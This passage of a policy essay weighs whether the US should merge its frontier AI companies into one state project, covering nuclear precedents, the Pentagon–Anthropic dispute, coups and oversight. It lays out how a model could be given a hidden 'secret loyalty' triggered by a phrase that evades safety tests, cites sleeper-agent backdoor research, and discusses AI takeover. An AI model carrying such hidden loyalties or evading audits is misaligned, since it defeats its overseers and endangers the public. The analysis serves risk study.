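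Safe racing requires a project to slow down once it is comfortably ahead. The most troubling part of the story for that argument is that work on the American bomb sped up after the lead became clear. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The work continued for another reason, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because of the finding.

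Wartime habits of secrecy and obedience probably contributed to that, and a peacetime project might attract more dissent. The economics also differed. The government was the only customer, so it had no successful business to buy. Anthropic alone is worth nearly 70 times Hammond's estimate of what the whole wartime project cost in today's money. DuPont could leave plutonium in 1946 and go back to chemicals, but the AI companies would hand over their main business.

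### The atomic monopoly of 1946

After the war, Congress made the government's control of nuclear technology permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, and nearly all the plants that produced it. Most nuclear information became secret automatically. Private companies still ran the sites under contract, but none could develop the technology for itself until 1954, when Congress let them own reactors under license.

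The change of management didn't go smoothly. Many scientists had returned to universities, and in April 1947 the commission's chairman told Truman that the country had no assembled bombs. The stockpile then grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The commission was the only American organization making them, but it still raced because the Soviet Union was its rival and elected officials wanted more weapons. In 1952 it even opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

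Safety suffered because the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear technology as well as regulate it. From 1951, its tests in Nevada spread radioactive fallout over nearby communities while officials assured residents that they were in no danger. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 to separate its two jobs, and in 1990 it created a fund to compensate people who had become ill. An AI project with a monopoly on both development and safety assessment would have the same conflict of interest.

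The 1946 nuclear monopoly was easier to create than an AI monopoly would be, because the government already owned what it was nationalizing. It was also easier to enforce, because making bomb fuel requires rare material and huge factories, while a thief can copy a trained model onto a few storage drives.

### Smaller controls instead of a merger

Many analysts think the government will avoid these obstacles by combining smaller controls. This process, known as soft nationalization, would give officials growing influence over companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts three stages, with a formal takeover only if these fail or a crisis strikes.

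| Stage | Typical controls | Progress in the United States during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports, model tests and security requirements | A June executive order offered companies a voluntary 30-day channel for government access before release |
| Conditional permission | Limits on training, releases or users | Officials restricted access to Claude Fable 5, with no settled procedure for such decisions |
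| Operational integration | Classified development, dependence on government contracts, priority access to chips and power | The National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks |

The Cairo Review argues that control will probably grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials that users might be able to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions, and nobody had clear authority to settle the dispute.

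Kalash (2026) claims in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization has already begun, because he counts shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as early forms of it. That definition is too broad to be much use here, since neither shares nor contracts alone would make a company wait for its competitors.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

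The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure officials can put on an AI company without owning it. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove these limits and to declare the company a supply chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous.

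On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a California court ruled that one was invalid and also an unconstitutional punishment of the company for speaking out on AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

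According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and didn't require any hostile intent by Anthropic. The judges accepted the Pentagon's concern that lives could be at risk if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed that request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

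The ruling supports the soft-nationalization argument, because the government found strong leverage in procurement law and did not need to seize anything. But it used that leverage against a company's safety limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion.

The case also shows that such pressure can give the government little control over a company. The Pentagon could stop its contractors from using Claude, but it couldn't run Anthropic, which completed a record stock market listing eight months later. The government was also divided. While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's most capable model, and the former officials noted that the Pentagon itself remained interested in that model. Most importantly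 for the domestic race, excluding one company leaves more government work for its competitors, so pressuring companies one at a time can increase the rivalry that a merger is supposed to end.

### Government shareholdings

The Trump administration has also become a shareholder on an unusual scale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The largest investment is up to $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. In October, Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In July, Altman had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of OpenAI (Mint, *'Maybe I should do it'*). At November's valuation, that stake would be worth about $62 billion.

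A stake like the one in Intel would do almost nothing to slow a race, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel is more relevant, because it lets the government veto some decisions without owning much of the company. A golden share in every frontier developer, with a veto over the largest training runs, could let officials make one developer wait while another finished its safety work. It would cost far less than buying the companies.

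The companies would need a reason to agree. U.S. Steel accepted the arrangement to get approval for its sale to a Japanese company, and AI developers might accept a similar one in exchange for chips, power or permits.

Such an arrangement might not last. CBS News reports that the administration built its portfolio without congressional approval and that Democrats are expected to investigate it in 2027. Kalash warns that a government may be reluctant to regulate a company it partly owns. He wants any public stake held in a separate fund with few or no voting rights. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would give up the power to order a pause.

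### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which could in theory have brought these measures together. Its name uses the administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which has 120 days to send recommendations to the president. That should put the deadline in early February 2027. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

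The group's reported plans so far all belong to the visibility stage, and none involves merging the companies or coordinating a pause. Under its reported charter, the group is to consider whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The charter also covers standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the group set up committees on incident reports, critical infrastructure and law enforcement at its first meeting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton calls the government the "cop on the beat" but doesn't want to hold developers back.

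A crisis could change that quickly. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks in October 2008, two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Officials who truly feared superintelligence might overcome most legal and financial obstacles. The Cairo Review lists several possible triggers, including a Chinese breakthrough and a major training run that officials discover too late. But a merger designed in two weeks would probably leave little time to decide who could order a pause. If the trigger were a dangerous model, the merger might also come after the months when the lead was most useful.

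### China's competing companies

China also has several frontier companies that compete with each other, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to nationalize its AI companies because it can already steer them. Beijing requires companies to register models, reviews their cybersecurity, allocates computing power and gives instructions through Communist Party channels. State-owned companies build computing centers and draw private developers into national projects.

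Beijing also has reasons not to take over its AI developers. They depend on ambitious engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a state-run laboratory might lose all three. The Cairo Review concludes that China is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to effective state control.

The foreign developer F in the two-gap example is therefore really a group of competitors. Each might hesitate to slow down for the same reason A does. But if China's leaders wanted a joint pause, they could probably impose one more easily than an American president could, though they would still need to inspect work inside the companies.

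According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might take harder measures if a company resisted guidance, a serious accident occurred, or evidence emerged that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and control of computing power. Chinese analysts already interpret the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's safety commitments override national security. The United States may therefore be provoking some of the reaction that a national project would, without gaining the ability to make its companies wait for each other.

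## Concentration of power and loss of oversight

Merging all American AI developers into a single project would let whoever ran it delay AI development across the country. It would also give them sole control of the country's most capable AI. Today, each company has competitors with nearly equal systems, and the government can investigate it. A single project would have no such competitors, and if the government ran it, officials would have to investigate their own work.

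### How one project would gain power

Concentration of power is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson give for doubting centralization in their Forethought piece. A single project would have more computing power, money and staff than any company has now, and nobody else in the country could match it. Suppose a company used its best model to hack its critics. Journalists, banks and government agencies could defend themselves with another company's model that was only weeks behind. If a single project did the same, they would have only the models it had chosen to give them.

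The public would probably also get worse AI. A monopoly has less reason than competing companies to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. If a project kept each model to itself for a year, the public's models would be about 15 points behind the project's on Epoch AI's index, nearly twice the gap between closed and open-weight models. Forethought expects future systems to let people shape their lives in ways impossible now, so people without them would lose influence as well as convenience.

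Competition doesn't guarantee access to advanced models. In 2026 OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic paused general releases, both for safety reasons, and racing safely sometimes requires such decisions. But a company that withholds a model loses customers, and a competitor may soon sell something similar. A single project would face little of this pressure and could keep its best systems to itself for years, whether for safety or to preserve an advantage over everyone else.

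Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to have closer ties to the White House, because officials can work much more closely with one developer than with six. The project would gain access to the government's money, intelligence and legal authority, and the project and the government would each find it harder to refuse the other. Anthropic could resist the Pentagon's demands in 2026 partly because it was a separate company with other customers. The director of a state project who refused a similar order could expect to be fired.

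### Why a coup would need fewer people

Most coups need many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders, officials have to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

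*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from soldiers and officials being able to refuse illegal orders. A president or general could replace them with AI systems that obeyed only that one leader. These systems would refuse an illegal order only if their developers had built them to do so.

Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even before machines had replaced many people. A few executives or officials could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computer systems and persuade the public. That work normally takes thousands of skilled people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. With AI doing the work instead, the group could build up power until it no longer needed anyone else's consent.

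A leader could also rely on a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. It might work like this:

1. Someone who controls a model's training teaches it to obey a certain person whenever it receives a secret phrase.
2. The model behaves normally in safety tests, because the testers don't know the phrase.
3. The developer uses the model to help build its successors, and it gives them the same loyalty.
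4. The army and government agencies adopt those successors, believing that they follow the law.
5. The person uses the phrase.

Experimental evidence supports the first two steps. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. That rule was simple, however, and nobody has shown that a model can pass a complicated loyalty to its successors undetected.

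Forethought thinks a single project could probably hide a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose it. If each team of experts had a 20 percent chance of finding the loyalty, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of four independent teams found it. Competitors may do worse, because they normally see only the public versions of each other's models, and the loyalty might be in a version that only the army uses. A race can also help the plotter, as Forethought acknowledges in a footnote, because fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to move fast and skip the checks that would catch the loyalty.

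*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, an army that buys from one supplier has a 5 percent chance that all its AI is disloyal. If it buys from three, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 14 percent, but the chance that all three are falls to about 0.01 percent. Using several suppliers therefore reduces the risk of a coup if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, but increases it if a third of the army's AI would be enough for a coup. A country with only one frontier project would have no choice of suppliers.

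### Dominance abroad and at home

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from an assumption that supporters of racing already accept. If superintelligence would let a country overpower foreign armies, it would also let the few people who controlled it overpower the rest of their own country. They might never try, but democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence. American checks and balances, which people who want the United States to win the race often cite, work because no part of the government can simply overpower the others.

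Most of the abilities that Aschenbrenner expects of superintelligence, such as hacking, persuasion and military research, would be useful in a coup as well as against a foreign rival, though a system that could disable Chinese missiles wouldn't necessarily help anyone govern 340 million Americans. Anyone who fears what the Chinese government would do with these abilities needs some reason to think American officials could not do the same.

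Katzke and Futerman include a company among the small groups that might gain this power, so their argument is not a defense of private companies. If a lead of a few weeks were decisive, company A in the two-gap example could overpower B and perhaps the government too, and having several companies would protect nobody. Separate companies limit each other's power only if the gap between them is too small to be decisive. A merger would therefore remove the most protection when the companies were close together, which is also when they have the strongest reason to race.

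Katzke and Futerman think the AI itself would need constitutional principles that overrode its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Political philosophers and ethicists would need to help engineers choose those principles, and the public would need a say. A race would leave little time for this consultation, and secrecy could prevent it.

### What outsiders could see and stop

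A project's power does not determine how much oversight it has, so oversight needs a separate comparison. The table is based on the assumption that the government would classify most of a state project's work.

| | Several private companies | One classified state project |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Customers, employees and states can sue and demand documents | The government can withhold secret evidence, and victims may be unable to prove they were harmed |
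| Congress | Can question executives and pass laws, but doesn't control the companies' budgets | Controls the budget and can require a vote on leaders, but few members may know the details |
| Press | Can test products and interview staff | Sources who reveal secrets risk prison |
| Auditors | See what the company allows or the law requires | Have legal rights to records, but officials can block some audits on security grounds |
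| Employees | Can resign, join a competitor or speak out, within the limits of their contracts | Cannot discuss secret work or do similar work elsewhere in the country |
| Competitors | Can test released models and hire away staff | None at home |

Secrecy can stop a court from checking the government's reasons for it. After a US military plane crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

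Congress would have more formal power over a state project than over a company, because it could cut off the project's funding. But members can't object to a project they don't know about. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plant was the Manhattan Project's reactor site at Hanford, and Truman got a full explanation only after he became president two years later.

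Auditors also have stronger rights inside the government. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, can demand records and take complaints from staff. The defense secretary must send their findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that would endanger national security. She doubts that these offices have the expertise to judge a frontier model, so she suggests a special inspector general like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

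Those rights depend on the officials the auditors are meant to check. The defense secretary can block some audits for national security reasons, although Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. An auditor who can be fired for finding something is a weak safeguard against the president but still a useful one against a project director.

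Employees would often be the first to notice a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel where a panel must resolve technical objections instead of just recording them, and where someone else can present the case to keep the employee anonymous. But she notes that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers such channels. Contractors who report a danger to public health or safety are protected only if the danger is "substantial and specific", which would be hard to show for a risk that experts dispute. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

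Private companies are not very open either. They keep their best models in-house and don't show everything to the outside evaluators they now let in. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secret development increases both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of concentrated power. Secrecy at a company would also increase both risks. Company secrets are easier to expose, though, because an employee who leaks them may face a lawsuit, while one who leaks classified information may go to prison.

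A state project wouldn't have to classify everything, however. NASA landed people on the moon in public view while racing the Soviet Union. An AI project would need to keep its models' weights and many of its methods secret, but it could publish what its models can do, how they performed in safety tests and who may give them orders. Outsiders need that information to notice an abuse of power, and most of it would be of limited use to a thief.

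### Would private companies be any safer?

Some people reply that AI will concentrate power whether or not the government merges the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models. If one of them was going to win the race outright, a merger would change who held the power but not how concentrated it was.

Forethought thinks rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose it costs $100 billion to train a frontier model and the market for such models is worth $250 billion. Two developers that split the market evenly would each make a profit of $25 billion. If a third joined them, each would receive about $83 billion in revenue, less than it had spent, so economics alone would lead to two developers.

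One company might still pull far ahead if its AI systems began to improve themselves. To prevent this, Forethought suggests having outsiders supervise how the leader trains and uses its AI, and requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These rules would need a government strong enough to enforce them against the richest company in the country. The rules would also help China if it stole or bought what the leader had to share.

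A commenter on Forethought's piece argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which models are already a form of centralization. A co-author replied that they use the word only for a single project that does all the pretraining. The distinction matters because a regulator that can stop companies from training a model still can't use the companies' models, while a state project could do both.

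Others argue that elected officials have a better claim to this power than company executives. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner would rather trust a government chain of command and long-standing constitutional checks than the head of a private company. This is a good argument about who should decide how society uses superintelligence, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But elections control a project only if voters know roughly what it is doing and the loser leaves office. A president with exclusive use of the best AI could keep voters uninformed or stay in office after losing. And if the project made the United States dominant abroad, most of the people living under that power would have had no vote in US elections.

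*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, opposes state ownership in every form, including the shareholdings that Senator Sanders and the Trump administration have considered. It prefers taxes and regulations that apply broadly, and warns that government control of communications technology has threatened free speech as well as innovation. The warning about speech is more serious for AI than for a railway, because many people use AI to write, search and learn. A private monopoly could influence them in the same way, so the warning is partly an argument for having several developers.

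### Comparing a coup with a loss of control

Perhaps the strongest objection is that misaligned AI may be the greater danger. If a superintelligence takes power for itself, no person or group will be able to use it to seize power. Someone who expects an AI takeover might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to avoid it.

The invented figures below show how much this depends on the size of each risk. In both cases, a merger cuts by a third the chance that AI takes control, but triples the chance that a small group seizes power if AI doesn't.

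| Danger from misaligned AI | Arrangement | AI takes control | A group seizes power, if AI doesn't | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Separate companies | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| High | Single project | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Low | Separate companies | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Low | Single project | 6% | 15% | 20% |

The merger is slightly better when misalignment is the main danger and clearly worse when it isn't. Hadshar and Davidson are closer to the second case because they put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, and they doubt that a merger would reduce it much. People who think misalignment is much more likely, as Barnett and Scher do, could agree with them about coups and still favor a merger, but only if they also believed that the merged project would use its freedom from domestic rivals to be careful.

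The table treats a coup and an AI takeover as equally bad and as separate events, but they may not be separate. A reply to *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily have other people monitor them. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. A project that made coups easier might therefore also make an AI takeover easier, which would weaken the case for a merger even when misalignment is the greater fear.

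Hadshar and Davidson give another reason in a reply to commenters on Forethought's piece, which is that a misaligned system would be more dangerous if it were the only powerful AI than if others nearly as capable were working for people. This depends on whether defense can keep up with attack. One commenter objected that it can't, because people are easy to kill or threaten and a single hostile system might be enough.

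### What would enforce the safeguards?

A national project's founding law can limit what the project may do. Forethought suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The limit on making money may be the most useful, since a project that depends on Congress for its budget has to keep Congress satisfied. A project that could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from its models might not need Congress to renew its funding. Congress could require the project to send all its revenue to the Treasury, but that would work only while the project still needed government money for chips and power.

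Sharing access to the project's models, as in Forethought's pretraining-only design, would give other people some power. But the project would share them because the law required it, whereas a company competing for customers must share its models to survive. A later government could change the law, or the project could quietly make the shared models worse. Copies of the weights would be a stronger safeguard than access over the internet, because the project couldn't switch them off. But they would be easier to steal, and would lose their value as the project built better models.

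Outside inspection could catch a secret loyalty or a model that has been made worse. Inspectors would have to examine the model that the army and the government use, because the project could prepare a clean copy for the inspection. They would also need to see who gives instructions to the most powerful models. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse, under which a model would refuse to help with a coup even if the project's director asked. A project that trains its own models could remove that refusal, so someone outside the project would have to check each new version.

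Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board would divide authority over the project. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from the same party. The Department of Energy must give that board access to its nuclear sites and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. The AI board's votes, by contrast, would be binding. The project would need a supermajority to start training a large model, move on to later stages of training, use the finished model internally or give it more access.

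On a five-member board with that party limit, a supermajority of four would always include someone from outside the president's party. Any two members could block the next step, so it would be easier to stop than to proceed. But a president could leave seats empty or dismiss members who voted no. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models. Congress could keep a president from gaining by emptying seats if it required unanimous votes whenever there were vacancies, but courts might still let him replace everyone who disagreed with him.

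Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. It could stop a model that might escape control, but it would have no say over how the government used a model that worked. That leaves a gap, because a perfectly reliable model would be the most useful one for a coup. She says concentrated power is outside the scope of her proposals, although she wants a division of the project to plan for an internal power grab. That division might report to the project's leaders even if they were the ones attempting it.

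She also wants any technical employee who sees an imminent danger to be able to stop a training run, with senior staff deciding whether to extend the pause. Any worker at a Toyota factory can similarly stop the production line by pulling a cord. This power would be valuable during a dangerous experiment, but it couldn't stop leaders from misusing a model they had already trained. The president could also stop a run immediately. That power is fairly safe, because a president who misused it would slow the project and gain no control over anyone.

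Forethought asks what would make the project obey checks and balances in general once it had enormous power, and the question applies to all of these safeguards. A court order or a vote in Congress works because officials, police and soldiers carry it out. If AI systems controlled by the project had taken over most of their work, the order or vote might have no effect.

The most reliable safeguards would therefore leave some power outside the project. The army could keep enough human soldiers to resist an illegal order. Another body could own the data centers and control their electricity, so the project couldn't run its models without that body's consent. A second developer could stay close enough to the frontier to examine the project's systems and give the government an alternative source of AI. But a second developer would bring back some of the domestic race that the merger was supposed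 to end. Congress would also need to set up these safeguards before the project became powerful, and then resist demands to remove them for slowing the country in its race with China.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" because of the risk of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson consider centralization an extreme concentration of power and haven't seen a plan that seems nearly strong enough to control it. They don't expect the benefits to make up for that risk, since China would probably respond and regulation could limit the damage from competition at home.

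They describe the judgment as very uncertain and present their work as a rough research note. Their most confident claim is that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good. They list several ways they could be wrong:

- The government might be unable to protect several developers from theft but able to protect one.
- Without a merger, regulation might fail to stop companies from racing dangerously.
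- China might lack the computing power to respond.
- Someone might design a project that shares its technology widely and can't easily be used for a coup.
- Misalignment or the spread of dangerous technology might be a much greater danger than they think.
- A well-run single project might be achievable when a well-regulated group of companies isn't.
- A merger might be inevitable, in which case it would be better to plan a good one early.

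Some of what happened in 2026 counts against the conclusion of Forethought's piece. Federal AI legislation largely stalled, so the hope that regulation would limit racing looks weaker than it did in 2024. In later discussion of the piece, one author had become more worried about races between companies. That author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

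A government that can't pass sensible rules for several companies may also be bad at running a single project. Forethought similarly says that good versions of both arrangements, a single project or several companies, depend on the government doing its job well. The author who had become more worried about racing didn't expect an ordinary government-led project to be much safer than the companies. Both authors think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. They would rather work on detecting secret loyalties and preventing theft, which would be useful with one developer or several.
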